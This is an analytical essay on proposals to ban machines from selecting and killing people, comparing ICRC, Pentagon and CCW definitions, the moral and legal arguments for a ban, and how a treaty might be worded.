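# Prohibiting machines from deciding to kill people: how to draw the line and whether it can hold

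## What the line would forbid, and what it means for it to hold

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Limited forms have existed for decades, such as naval guns that fire on incoming missiles by themselves and, on a strict reading, landmines. Since the early 2010s, many governments, churches, campaigners and researchers have called for a rule that would keep any machine from deciding to kill a person. Such a rule can be addressed either to machines or to people. The example of a small attack drone shows how the two forms differ.

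### A drone that loses its radio link

Drone pilots in Ukraine often lose the signal shortly before impact because of Russian jamming, so many of their drones carry software to guide them the rest of the way. Pavlov and Hunder, in Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), describe drones that lock onto a target's image in the onboard camera and keep flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. According to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, the pilot identifies the target by eye, selects it and marks it for the guidance system. The software then tracks the target, and the drone finishes the flight alone if jamming cuts the video or the control link.

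Once the link is gone, nobody can call the drone back, and it will strike or abort according to instructions that somebody wrote earlier. It is still not an autonomous weapon under the two most widely cited definitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, calls a weapon autonomous when sensor readings trigger the strike on the basis of a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or infrared signature of a type of vehicle. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) expressly excludes weapons whose only autonomy lies in navigation or in locking on to a pre-defined target. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the US armed forces, puts the drone in a "semi-autonomous" class, for weapons meant to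 engage only targets that an operator has selected, even if software guides the weapon to the target. The classification under both texts depends on who picked the target, and the pilot did that before the link failed.

A small change can make a drone an autonomous weapon. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described an operator who guides the drone only to the area where the target lies. If contact then fails, the drone searches for the target and identifies it independently. If it then attacks what it finds, it meets both definitions of an autonomous weapon. The general problem with such weapons, according to the ICRC (2026), is that the user cannot determine in advance who or what they will strike, or exactly when and where.

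Some drones now in service are harder to classify. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that his guidance system has a memory bank trained on "motorcycles, cars, and so on", and that when he sets a point during the approach to a car, the software adjusts to the car. If the software only corrects his aim, Mex chose the target, but if two cars were side by side, it would be difficult to say whether he or the software chose which one to hit.

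Military writers usually describe the human's role by its position in a "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself but a person can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous class and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised autonomous class. The Pentagon counts supervised weapons as autonomous because they can still select and engage targets alone, even if a person can override them.

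The difference between "on" and "out of" the loop is one of degree, according to *Warfare* (2026), a short encyclopedia entry. Its example is a sentry gun that fires at any moving object within a set area. The commander who switched the gun on can also switch it off, which looks like supervision, but the gun reacts far faster than anyone watching it could. The entry therefore classifies the gun as out of the loop.

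The jammed drone also complicates these terms, because its pilot occupies all three positions within one flight. He is in the loop when he marks the target, on the loop while he can still steer away, and out of the loop for the last seconds. An essay in War on the Rocks objects to the whole vocabulary because it implies continuous human oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack. The objection is fair, since nobody can recall an artillery shell after firing it. The terms are still usable if they are applied to a given moment of an attack rather than to the weapon as a whole.

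### Two proposals that are easy to confuse

The machine-decision ban categorically forbids machines from deciding to kill a person, however well they perform. The human-decision rule permits lethal force only when a human decides to use it. Machines may assist, and the rule doesn't specify how much of the finding, tracking and steering they do.

The two often lead to the same result. For example, a pilot who marks an occupied tank, decides to destroy it and then loses the link has complied with both.

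Suppose a commander draws a boundary on a map and sends the drone to attack any enemy soldier inside it. Part of this arrangement already exists. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its own target but relied on a map drawn by a human. The commander can say that a human decided on lethal force, because she chose the area, the hour and the kind of target. The ICRC's position gives her some support, since it holds that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, even if proponents of these systems talk about machines "deciding". On that reading she has kept the human-decision rule, but she has still broken the machine-decision ban because software chose which soldier would die.

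Conversely, an attack can break the human-decision rule while arguably complying with the machine-decision ban. Suppose a pilot marks a truck only so that his drone will follow it while he waits for word on who is inside. The drone loses its signal. An engineer had set it to continue to its mark whenever that happens, so it does, and it kills the driver. No software selected the driver, since the drone followed the pilot's mark and the engineer's default setting, but no human had decided to kill him. If the engineer had made "abort" the default, the drone would have complied with both proposals, because neither prevents a machine from breaking off an attack.

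A lawyer could contest both verdicts. If the human must decide on each particular person, the commander with the map fails the human-decision rule too. If a preset default counts as a machine's decision, the truck case violates the ban. Supporters of human decision usually try to address the first problem by demanding meaningful human control, which means that a human has enough information, time and authority to determine whether force is used. States still disagree about these definitions, which affect how real cases are judged.

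### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds anyone who uses an autonomous weapon in war, with or without a new rule. Three of its duties matter most here.

The duty of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It also protects fighters who are surrendering or who are defenceless because of wounds or sickness.

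The duty of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must make this comparison before each attack, in light of its particular circumstances.

The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm. After launch, they must still do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

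The ICRC stresses that these duties fall on human commanders and combatants. Since nobody intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated, the user has to judge in advance every strike it might make, wherever and whenever it is active. With the drone that has a locked target, the user has to judge a strike on one vehicle over a few seconds, but with the drone that searches, the user may have to judge strikes on every vehicle in a district for as long as the battery lasts. A person's status can change within seconds from lawful target to protected casualty. The law requires only feasible precautions, so a pilot does not breach the duty to cancel an attack merely because the enemy has jammed the link and made cancelling impossible. The ICRC adds, however, that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse the user from precautions that another available weapon would have allowed.

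Both proposals go beyond these duties. The ICRC doubts that software working from generalised profiles can recognise a surrender or judge whether a civilian has joined the fighting. If engineers one day built software that could, the legal objection would weaken, but the machine-decision ban would still apply.

States discuss new rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Separate protocols cover particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The member states decide by consensus, so individual countries can block proposals that have broad support, as A News explained in its account of the talks.

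The idea is older than the diplomacy. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 short story, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow a human being to come to harm. That is much wider than either modern proposal, since it would rule out armed robots altogether. Asimov also imagined it as built into the machine rather than set by treaty. The political history begins around 2013, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started its work and the worldwide Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement first urged governments to weigh the harm that such weapons might do to people, according to the Movement's *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapons*. The CCW process began in the same year. By 2020 more than 4,500 AI and robotics researchers, some 250 organisations, 30 states and the UN Secretary-General had called for a treaty ban, according to *FLI's Position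 on Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2020), a statement for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. In 2023 the Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly urged states to conclude negotiations by 2026. States missed that target when their November 2026 conference in Geneva agreed only to two more years of expert talks.

### Three ways in which the line can fail

A prohibition like this is of little use if it doesn't last after it is signed. Stability here means that the line keeps its meaning, the parties observe it under pressure, and the machines stay within it. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

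The line can lose its meaning even when everyone acts in good faith. The 2023 directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The swarm may not attack just any tank, because the Department of Defense does not count a general class of targets, such as every tank of a certain model, as a specific target group. But the directive gives no test for when a scattered formation stops being the group that the operator selected, so it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for its tanks one by one. If commanders get used to treating scattered targets as the same group, more weapons will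 choose their own targets without any change to the directive's wording.

A definition's wording can also change without changing its meaning. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that when the Pentagon reissued the directive that year, it dropped the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon. The glossary defines an operator as a person, so the definition still covers the same weapons. But it now depends on that glossary entry, so anyone checking a later revision would have to read both.

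Parties can change their conduct even when everyone understands the line. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must still make the final call on each target. The human stays in the loop because of a working procedure, which an order could change overnight. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported in June 2026 that revised US targeting doctrine anticipates a shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and that it contemplates completely autonomous systems because of the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always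 in the loop for critical operational decisions. The passage concerns future targeting and doesn't prove that any unit has changed its practice, but it does show a major military preparing to move a line it says it observes today.

The United States would not have to break its own policy to do so, either. War on the Rocks points out that the 2023 directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve many of them before development and again before fielding, but its Deputy Secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

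The remaining source of failure is the machine. The expert whom UNN interviewed gave the example of a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own, which a system error along the way could turn into a threat to friendly forces or civilians. The ICRC is more worried about weapons that use machine learning, whose functioning can change after an attack has begun, and about complex swarms, which may show behaviour that nobody designed into any single drone. These are warnings, not accounts of incidents, but militaries plan for such errors. In the 2023 directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A categorical ban has no acceptable level of failure, so a weapon that a safety office would approve could still put its owner in breach.

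### Stability without enforcement

A rule is enforceable if someone can detect a breach and penalize the violator. Enforceability helps a line to hold, but it is not the same as holding. Jones judges that the Biological Weapons Convention has done more good than harm without an enforcement mechanism, though Jones's statement offers no evidence for this. The ICRC's examples are more specific. States renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868, and a CCW protocol prohibits blinding laser weapons. According to the ICRC, full compliance was possible because nobody had yet fielded these weapons, so no army had to give one up.

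Autonomous weapons fit that pattern only in part. Armed forces already use them, but the ICRC argues that they now use them against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, so states could still prohibit the kind that targets people before it spreads. There is at least one disputed exception. According to a 2021 UN report recounted by Just Security, government forces in Libya used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against logistics convoys and retreating fighters without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes.

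A line can also be enforced without being stable. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations called this standard deliberately vague, because the right level varies with the environment in which the weapon operates. An inspector with access to every unit and the power to punish could enforce the standard strictly for years while the amount of judgment that counted as appropriate shrank.

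## Choosing the reason for the line

People support a ban on machines deciding to kill for different reasons. Some think the machines make too many mistakes, while others would object even to a machine that never made one. Both groups can back the same treaty while the machines are unreliable, but the first group loses its reason to keep it if they become reliable. The reason that drafters choose therefore affects how long the rule can last. The five most common reasons are unreliability, cheap killing at scale, the need for human legal judgement, a gap in responsibility, and human dignity.

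### Unreliability

The argument from unreliability against autonomous weapons has two premises. Armed forces should not use a weapon that wrongly kills more people than the alternative would, and autonomous weapons would wrongly kill more people than soldiers do. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) defends the second premise. It argues that telling a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier who is trying to surrender, often requires reading intentions from a tone of voice or a facial expression, and it doubts that engineers could ever program a machine to do this reliably. The AI company Anthropic has also argued from reliability.

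The second premise describes machines at a particular time, so it can become false. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin expects that it will. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It can carry radar that penetrates walls and combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It feels no fear or anger, and it need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

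Arkin compares such robots with soldiers as they actually behave. In a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office, about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating non-combatants, which meant damaging their property or hitting or kicking them without need. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. These figures are a good reason not to judge robots against a perfectly lawful soldier. However, they don't show how often soldiers kill wrongly, and Arkin had no comparable figures for robots. His laboratory had tested its prototype system only in simulation.

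In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin thinks there might be a moral imperative to use robots if they came to obey the law better than soldiers do. He points out that Human Rights Watch took the same view of precision-guided bombs in cities. But he supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, and says he is "not averse" to a ban, although he doubts that anyone could enforce one.

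Suppose that soldiers wrongly kill five people per 100 engagements, and machines three. Banning the machines and sending soldiers instead would then lead to two more wrongful deaths per 100 engagements. The argument from unreliability would no longer support the ban, and its first premise would be a reason against sending the soldiers.

Human Rights Watch replies that soldiers' emotions also protect people, because most humans are very reluctant to kill. This reply is weaker than it seems, because if compassion prevents wrongful killings, the soldiers' figure of 5 already includes that effect. The figure doesn't include cases where a soldier spares an enemy he could lawfully have shot, which a machine that follows the law perfectly might never do.

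A better reply is to ask where the figure of 3 comes from, because an error rate measured in the desert is poor evidence about a city. Before states banned cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, their defenders described lawful attacks on isolated targets in empty deserts. Armed forces then used them in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. But the weakness of desert evidence is a reason to test the machines in cities, and a machine could pass those tests.

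### Cheap killing at scale

An error rate measures wrongful deaths per attack but not the number of attacks. For this reason, the AI researcher Stuart Russell thinks both sides have paid too much attention to accuracy (*Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2022). American and British diplomats generally argue that autonomous targeting can reduce the risk to civilians. Russell answers that the diplomats assume armed forces will use autonomous weapons much as they use remotely piloted drones. If more parties use autonomous weapons, more often and in less clear-cut settings, civilian deaths could rise even though each attack is more accurate.

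Suppose that cheaper force doubles the number of engagements to 200. The machines now wrongly kill 6 people, against the 5 whom soldiers would have killed in 100 engagements. If soldiers err at a rate *h* and machines at a lower rate *m*, the machines do more harm overall once engagements grow by a factor of more than *h*/*m*. Here that factor is 5/3, which means about 167 engagements. If engineers cut the machines' error rate to 1 in 100, engagements would have to grow more than fivefold. This version of the argument therefore also weakens as accuracy improves, but it can still hold after the argument from unreliability fails. It also assumes that the extra engagements don't replace other uses of force. If they replaced artillery fire that would have killed more civilians, the machines could reduce the total harm.

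Nobody knows how much more governments would fight if fighting took fewer soldiers' lives and less labour. Kyle Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit and opposes a ban, modelled the question while he was a student. He assumed that civilians make up half of all casualties. On his figures, robots increase total casualties only if governments count the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines as more than a third of the total cost of war. He thinks casualties could rise or fall. He also objects that remotely controlled vehicles spare soldiers' lives just as well, so a ban on autonomy would not remove the temptation to go to war. He is right about soldiers' lives, but he overlooks a point raised by a commenter on his post, that remotely controlled vehicles need operators and autonomous weapons reduce the labour that killing takes.

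Russell's main argument is about deliberate killing, and it depends on how little labour autonomous weapons need. Since no human has to supervise each weapon, a few people could launch any number of them. Russell imagines a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, and a shipping container that holds a million of them. Someone could program such a swarm to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city. He argues that states should ban these weapons because they have already accepted, with biological weapons, that cheap weapons of mass destruction make them less safe.

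This argument gets stronger as the machines improve, because a swarm that identifies its victims accurately is more useful for a massacre. Human Rights Watch adds that even hardened troops may turn on a ruler who orders them to fire on their own people, whereas a ruler with autonomous weapons needn't fear this.

The argument doesn't cover every autonomous weapon. It applies to the container of quadcopters but not to a single expensive tank that chooses its own targets. In 2019 Russell joined a small group of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons who considered a compromise that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload for these weapons. Their model was the 1868 agreement against exploding bullets, which covered projectiles under 400 grams. Russell thinks such a treaty would be better than nothing. But it would concede that machines may decide whom to kill, and manufacturers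 would keep pressing for smaller weapons. A drafter who cares only about how many weapons one person can release could accept the concession.

### Human legal judgement

The legal argument starts from the duties of distinction and proportionality. Applying them requires interpreting a situation and weighing unlike things against each other, and the law assigns this task to people. When a machine selects and attacks a target by itself, no person has made that judgement about the attack, so the attack does not meet the law's requirements.

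The law needs a lot of interpretation. For example, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it was likely to cause harm of a certain gravity, would cause that harm directly, and was meant to help one side against the other. A man who shoots at soldiers may be fighting for the enemy or defending his family from looters in uniform. Proportionality is even harder to judge. The usual test is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack, and Human Rights Watch notes that what is reasonable depends partly on ethics and on the circumstances at that moment. A commander who approves an autonomous weapon's launch hours before it attacks has to rely on a programmer's prediction of how it will respond.

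If the judgement has to be human because machines judge badly, the argument is a form of the objection that machines are unreliable, and it would not apply to reliable ones. Arkin sees no fundamental scientific barrier to machines that behave better than soldiers, and he has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack the law forbids.

The other possibility is that the law requires a human judge however good the machine's answers are. Even if a program could predict the correct verdict more often than any judge reached it, many people would still say that a defendant was entitled to a human who had considered the case and could reconsider it. On this view, a soldier likewise has a duty to consider before killing, and nobody can hand that duty to a machine. Human Rights Watch quotes one expert who holds that the authority to start using lethal force must stay with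 a human who has a duty to make an informed decision first. Even a machine that outperforms soldiers should then only advise them.

Bogosian objects that soldiers don't deliberate in this way. Infantry often fire at positions to keep the enemy's heads down, and they memorise their rules of engagement, which he calls an algorithm. In an artillery strike, an observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, and a gun crew fires. No one person considers whether the killing is right. The comparison with a court is also weak, since armies give the enemy no hearing or appeal.

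In Bogosian's own example, though, people consider a particular place at a particular time and can refuse to fire on it. His objection shows that the law can't require a separate deliberation about each person killed without condemning much of ordinary warfare, but the law may still require deliberation about each attack. Lukas Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, would allow the judgement to come even earlier. He holds that a commander who authorises a system to attack certain categories of target within set limits has delegated only the execution of that decision. If drafters accept this, the legal argument no longer rules out autonomous weapons, even with no change in the machines.

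### The gap in responsibility

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not malfunctioned and has a reason for bombing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human had done this, prosecutors would charge a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge when a machine does it.

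Sparrow argues that nobody can be held responsible when an autonomous weapon chooses the wrong target. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and they could not predict what the system would learn. The officer who sent it did not control its choice. The machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow also argues that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He calls this the least respect we owe an enemy, since without it we treat people like vermin. He allows for accidents in which nobody is at fault, but concludes that it is unethical to use a kind of weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

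Greater autonomy makes this problem worse, because the more a machine's choices are its own, the less its commander controls them. Sparrow compares such a machine to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape the commander's control but not mature enough to bear the blame. A machine could bear the blame only if it could suffer and deserve punishment. But then its death would matter as much as a soldier's, and there would be no point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

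Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the comparison. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them fight in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings the children carried out. People who give weapons to someone unfit to use them are responsible for the results, and so are people who deploy nearly autonomous robots.

For simpler robots, Simpson and Müller borrow the engineering idea of a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a structure is required to have. A bridge, for example, has to withstand certain loads and floods. If it collapses because the builders used too much sand in the concrete, they are to blame, but if it meets the standard and falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, nobody is to blame for the deaths. Governments could set a tolerance level for robots too. Regulators would be responsible for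 setting too lax a standard, engineers for a robot that didn't meet the standard, and commanders for using a robot outside its limits. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody would be to blame for some wrongful deaths.

Simpson and Müller permit it only under two conditions. The enemy's non-combatants must face a lower risk of unjust death than they would from an all-human force, and that risk must be as low as the technology allows. This could be called unfair, because one side's soldiers escape danger while the other side's civilians remain exposed. Simpson and Müller compare these civilians to villagers living below a new dam. The dam might burst, but if it makes drowning less likely overall, the villagers benefit even if others benefit more.

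In the example, the machines meet the first condition at 100 engagements. At 200 they appear to fail it, because the condition concerns the total risk from a force's operations, and 6 deaths in the same population is a higher risk than 5. Simpson and Müller also take seriously the objection that such weapons make going to war too easy, but they still conclude, "Regulate; don't ban."

Their answer to Sparrow works well for a commander like Kony, who expected unjust killings. It is less convincing for an officer who tested a weapon honestly and had no reason to think it would bomb prisoners. Filler would hold that officer responsible anyway. He regards any gap in responsibility as an institution's choice, and notes that the US Navy relieves a captain of command if her ship collides with another through negligence while she is asleep. But losing a command is not a conviction for a war crime.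 Human Rights Watch notes that commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes only if they knew or should have known of them, and that a machine without intentions commits no crime. Victims who sued would often face governments' immunity from such claims.

States could change these laws to hold a named officer responsible for everything a weapon does. Sparrow objects that the officer might then be punished for something she could not control. That would be unjust, but a state might accept the injustice, and officers might agree to the risk when they take the post. Legislation could therefore close the gap in responsibility, which might otherwise remain however accurate the weapons became.

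### Human dignity

The argument from dignity is an objection even to a machine that kills only lawful targets. Its main premise is that whoever kills a person must be able to grasp the value of that person's life. A machine can't do this, so it treats its victim as an object. Human Rights Watch made this argument in a 2018 report and said it would hold even if the weapons adequately protected human life. The report cites Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who distinguished whether machines can target properly from whether they should have power over life and death at all.

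Human Rights Watch gives the argument a legal basis in the Martens Clause, which first appeared in an 1899 treaty on land warfare. Where no specific treaty applies, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Majorities in several surveys oppose autonomous weapons, which is relevant to public conscience. Some lawyers read the clause as a reminder that custom still applies, some as an independent standard that can make a weapon unlawful, and others as a guide for interpreting other rules. Because they disagree, a state that wants to be sure of a prohibition would need a new treaty. The clause helped produce such a treaty in 1995, when states banned blinding lasers.

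The most difficult objection is that ordinary weapons don't grasp the value of a life either, and an artillery crew may never see the people it kills. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, rests part of his case against autonomous weapons on the respect that combatants owe each other. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), a reply in the same journal, calls the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory.

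A supporter of the ban can answer that dignity concerns the decision to kill, and that with artillery a human made that decision. This distinguishes the shell from the robot only if deciding to fire on a trench shows enough respect for each unknown soldier in it. If it does, one can ask why deciding to send a robot into the same trench doesn't. The best answer is probably that the gunner's decision determines where the shell will land, while the robot makes a further choice among the people it finds. Readers will disagree about whether that difference is decisive, and no experiment could settle the disagreement.

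Simpson and Müller object instead that convention largely determines what counts as disrespect, and that people will get used to killer robots as they got used to artillery and self-checkout tills. The prediction may be right, but it is a weak moral argument, since people have also got used to practices that degraded others. It matters more to whether a ban would last. Of the reasons for a ban, dignity is the least likely to be weakened by better engineering, but a ban based on it could lose support as people get used to the machines.

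### The price of a ban and what each reason recommends

Critics say that a ban would sacrifice civilians to a principle. In the example, this is true at 100 engagements, where two people die who would have lived if machines had done the fighting, and these people have dignity too. Simpson and Müller ask why civilians would not reasonably agree to the lower risk. They concede that some might prefer a greater risk from humans to a smaller one from robots, but doubt that this preference will last. Filler rejects the idea that a machine's consistency amounts to morality, but says that a commander who turns down a system that better distinguishes civilians from combatants accepts avoidable harm in order to feel innocent.

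Supporters of a ban have a partial answer. Human Rights Watch argues that semi-autonomous weapons can use comparable technology to track targets precisely while a human decides whether to fire. If soldiers using these weapons also wrongly killed in only 3 of 100 engagements, the ban would cause no additional wrongful deaths. But if they wrongly killed in 4, perhaps because they sometimes overruled good advice, the ban would lead to one more death per 100 engagements. And where jamming or speed leaves no time for a human decision, soldiers might have to choose between using a worse weapon and not attacking. Heyns accepted the implication, holding that if autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable, no level of technical competence can justify them.

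The table applies each reason to the example, on the assumption that each wrongful engagement kills one person. The baseline is always 100 engagements by soldiers, who wrongly kill 5 people.

| Reason | What could make it lapse | 100 machine engagements, 3 wrongful deaths | 200 machine engagements, 6 wrongful deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Machines that err less often than soldiers | Use the machines | Use them, but cap engagements at 166 |
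| Scale, through more frequent use | Accuracy that improves faster than use grows | No objection | Cap the number of engagements or ban the machines |
| Scale, through deliberate massacre | An effective limit on how many weapons one person can release | Ban cheap swarms, whatever their accuracy | The same |
| Legal judgement, because machines judge badly | Machines that apply the law as well as people do | Use the machines if the 3 reflects sound legal judgement | Use them within a cap |
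| Legal judgement, because the law requires a human | A looser view of how early the human may decide | Let the machine advise and a human decide | The same |
| Responsibility | A law that makes someone answer for every death | No use until such a law exists | The same |
| Dignity | A change in what people regard as disrespect | Ban the machines, at a cost of two lives | Ban the machines, which also saves one life |

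The reasons also support different rules. Dignity leads most directly to the machine-decision ban, and the duty of human judgement leads most directly to the human-decision rule. Unreliability supports a moratorium with tests, which is close to Arkin's position.

Drafters may win more signatures by citing several reasons for the prohibition. But if a treaty's preamble mentions errors alongside dignity, a state with a very accurate weapon can later argue that part of the treaty's purpose no longer applies and ask for an exemption. To prevent this, the drafters would have to write that good performance is no ground for an exemption, and be ready to defend that rule when machines perform better than soldiers.

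## Wording the prohibition

Drafters who have settled on a reason for the ban still have to say what a machine may not do. They can borrow from existing definitions of autonomous weapons, but those serve other purposes. The legal publication Lawfare points out that the Pentagon's definition mainly determines which weapons need an extra internal review. If such a definition is too broad, it creates some unnecessary paperwork. In a categorical ban, the same definition would outlaw the guns that ships use against incoming missiles, and the states that own those guns would probably not sign.

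The drafters have to choose which function to forbid, which targets to protect, how much autonomy to allow, and whether the rule applies outside war.

### Four existing wordings

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive calls a weapon autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. No revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 wording is still the one to use.

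Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and those "designed or used to target humans directly". The ICRC (2026) repeated the second recommendation in a working paper for the last meeting of the CCW's expert group. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal under a set of limits, including that armed forces use them only against "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bridge or a farmhouse becomes a military objective only because of where it stands or how someone uses it, so an autonomous weapon could not attack one.

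The CCW's expert group adopted its own text by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes the central phrase, which describes a lethal autonomous weapon as "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The group's chair called this a working characterisation. It describes the weapons that the rest of the text covers but does not prohibit them.

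The philosophers Lundgren and Wood think no single definition can serve treaty drafters, engineers and military trainers alike. They offer a base definition and a list of terms to add as needed. The base definition covers "machine-based" weapon systems that, once switched on and "if properly functioning", can find, choose and attack targets with no human input at the time. The additions include the level of autonomy, the functions the machine performs alone, whether its designers meant it to kill, and whether it attacks people or objects. They take no position on which of these weapons should be legal.

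Some of their changes to the Pentagon's wording look pedantic but affect what the definition covers. "Machine-based" excludes attack dogs and the incendiary bats that the United States experimented with in the Second World War. "If properly functioning" includes a broken weapon that temporarily can't select targets, which would otherwise escape any rule about weapons that can. A ban would also need to deal with the opposite fault. If a software error makes a weapon fire without waiting for the approval it needs, a machine may kill someone whom no human chose, yet nobody has built or used an autonomous weapon under either definition.

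### Selecting, engaging or deciding

"Decide" is a poor word for a treaty, although campaigners usually say that machines must not "decide" to kill. Lundgren and Wood hold that machines never make decisions in any sense that matters to ethics or law, and only "execute processes". The ICRC says something similar. On this view, a rule against machines deciding to kill forbids nothing, and a government could field a drone that finds its own targets while insisting that the drone decides nothing. Drafters can avoid the problem by naming a function instead, such as selecting a target. People can usually establish whether a pilot or a program picked the vehicle that a drone hit, even if they disagree about whether software makes decisions.

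All the wordings refer to selecting a target and engaging or attacking it. The CCW group spent much of 2025 arguing over whether to include "identify". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* quotes an earlier draft covering weapons that "can select and engage a target". The chair's team later put "identify" back, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, and it stayed in the final text.

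Adding "identify" to "select and engage" narrows the definition, although it sounds stricter. If a weapon must do all three to count as autonomous, its owner can avoid the definition by giving any one of the tasks to a person. Suppose an officer loads a photograph of an enemy commander into a drone, which then searches a town for that face and attacks when it finds a match. The officer selected the target, and the drone identified and engaged him. The Pentagon would probably class this drone as semi-autonomous because an operator selected an individual target. But the software determines which person the drone kills, and if it mistakes the commander's brother for him, the drone kills a man nobody selected.

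The Pentagon's glossary doesn't help much here. It defines target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement, but under its definitions semi-autonomous weapons can also identify potential targets, as long as an operator controls which ones to attack.

Replacing "and" with "or" makes the wording too broad. Lundgren and Wood discuss a definition by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard that covers machines able to "identify, select or attack" a target without intervention. These words cover the drone with the photograph, but they also cover a homing missile, which attacks without intervention once someone has fired it. Taddeo and Blanchard add further conditions that exclude simple missiles. For a ban, "identify or select" is probably better than either version, because it covers the drone with the photograph and leaves out ordinary artillery.

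It would still leave an argument about the jammed drone, because its software has to recognise the marked vehicle again in every new camera frame. Drafters could settle this by distinguishing between following a target that has stayed in view, as the jammed drone does, and finding one afresh, as the drone with the photograph does.

### People, and people inside objects

The ICRC's proposed ban protects people whom a weapon targets directly, but not people inside a legitimate target. A tank is a military objective by nature and usually has a crew of three or four. Under the proposal, an autonomous weapon could search a valley for tanks and choose which one to destroy, and so which crew would die. The proposal is therefore narrower than the machine-decision ban.

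Whether this is acceptable depends on the reason for the rule. If the worry is that machines can't tell fighters from civilians, the ICRC's line is sensible, because software recognises a type of tank more reliably than it recognises a combatant. Lundgren and Wood add that targeting vehicles simplifies the moral and legal questions, although they accept that designers may intend such a weapon to kill the people inside. Someone who objects on grounds of dignity will find it harder to explain why a machine may choose which tank crew to kill but not which infantryman.

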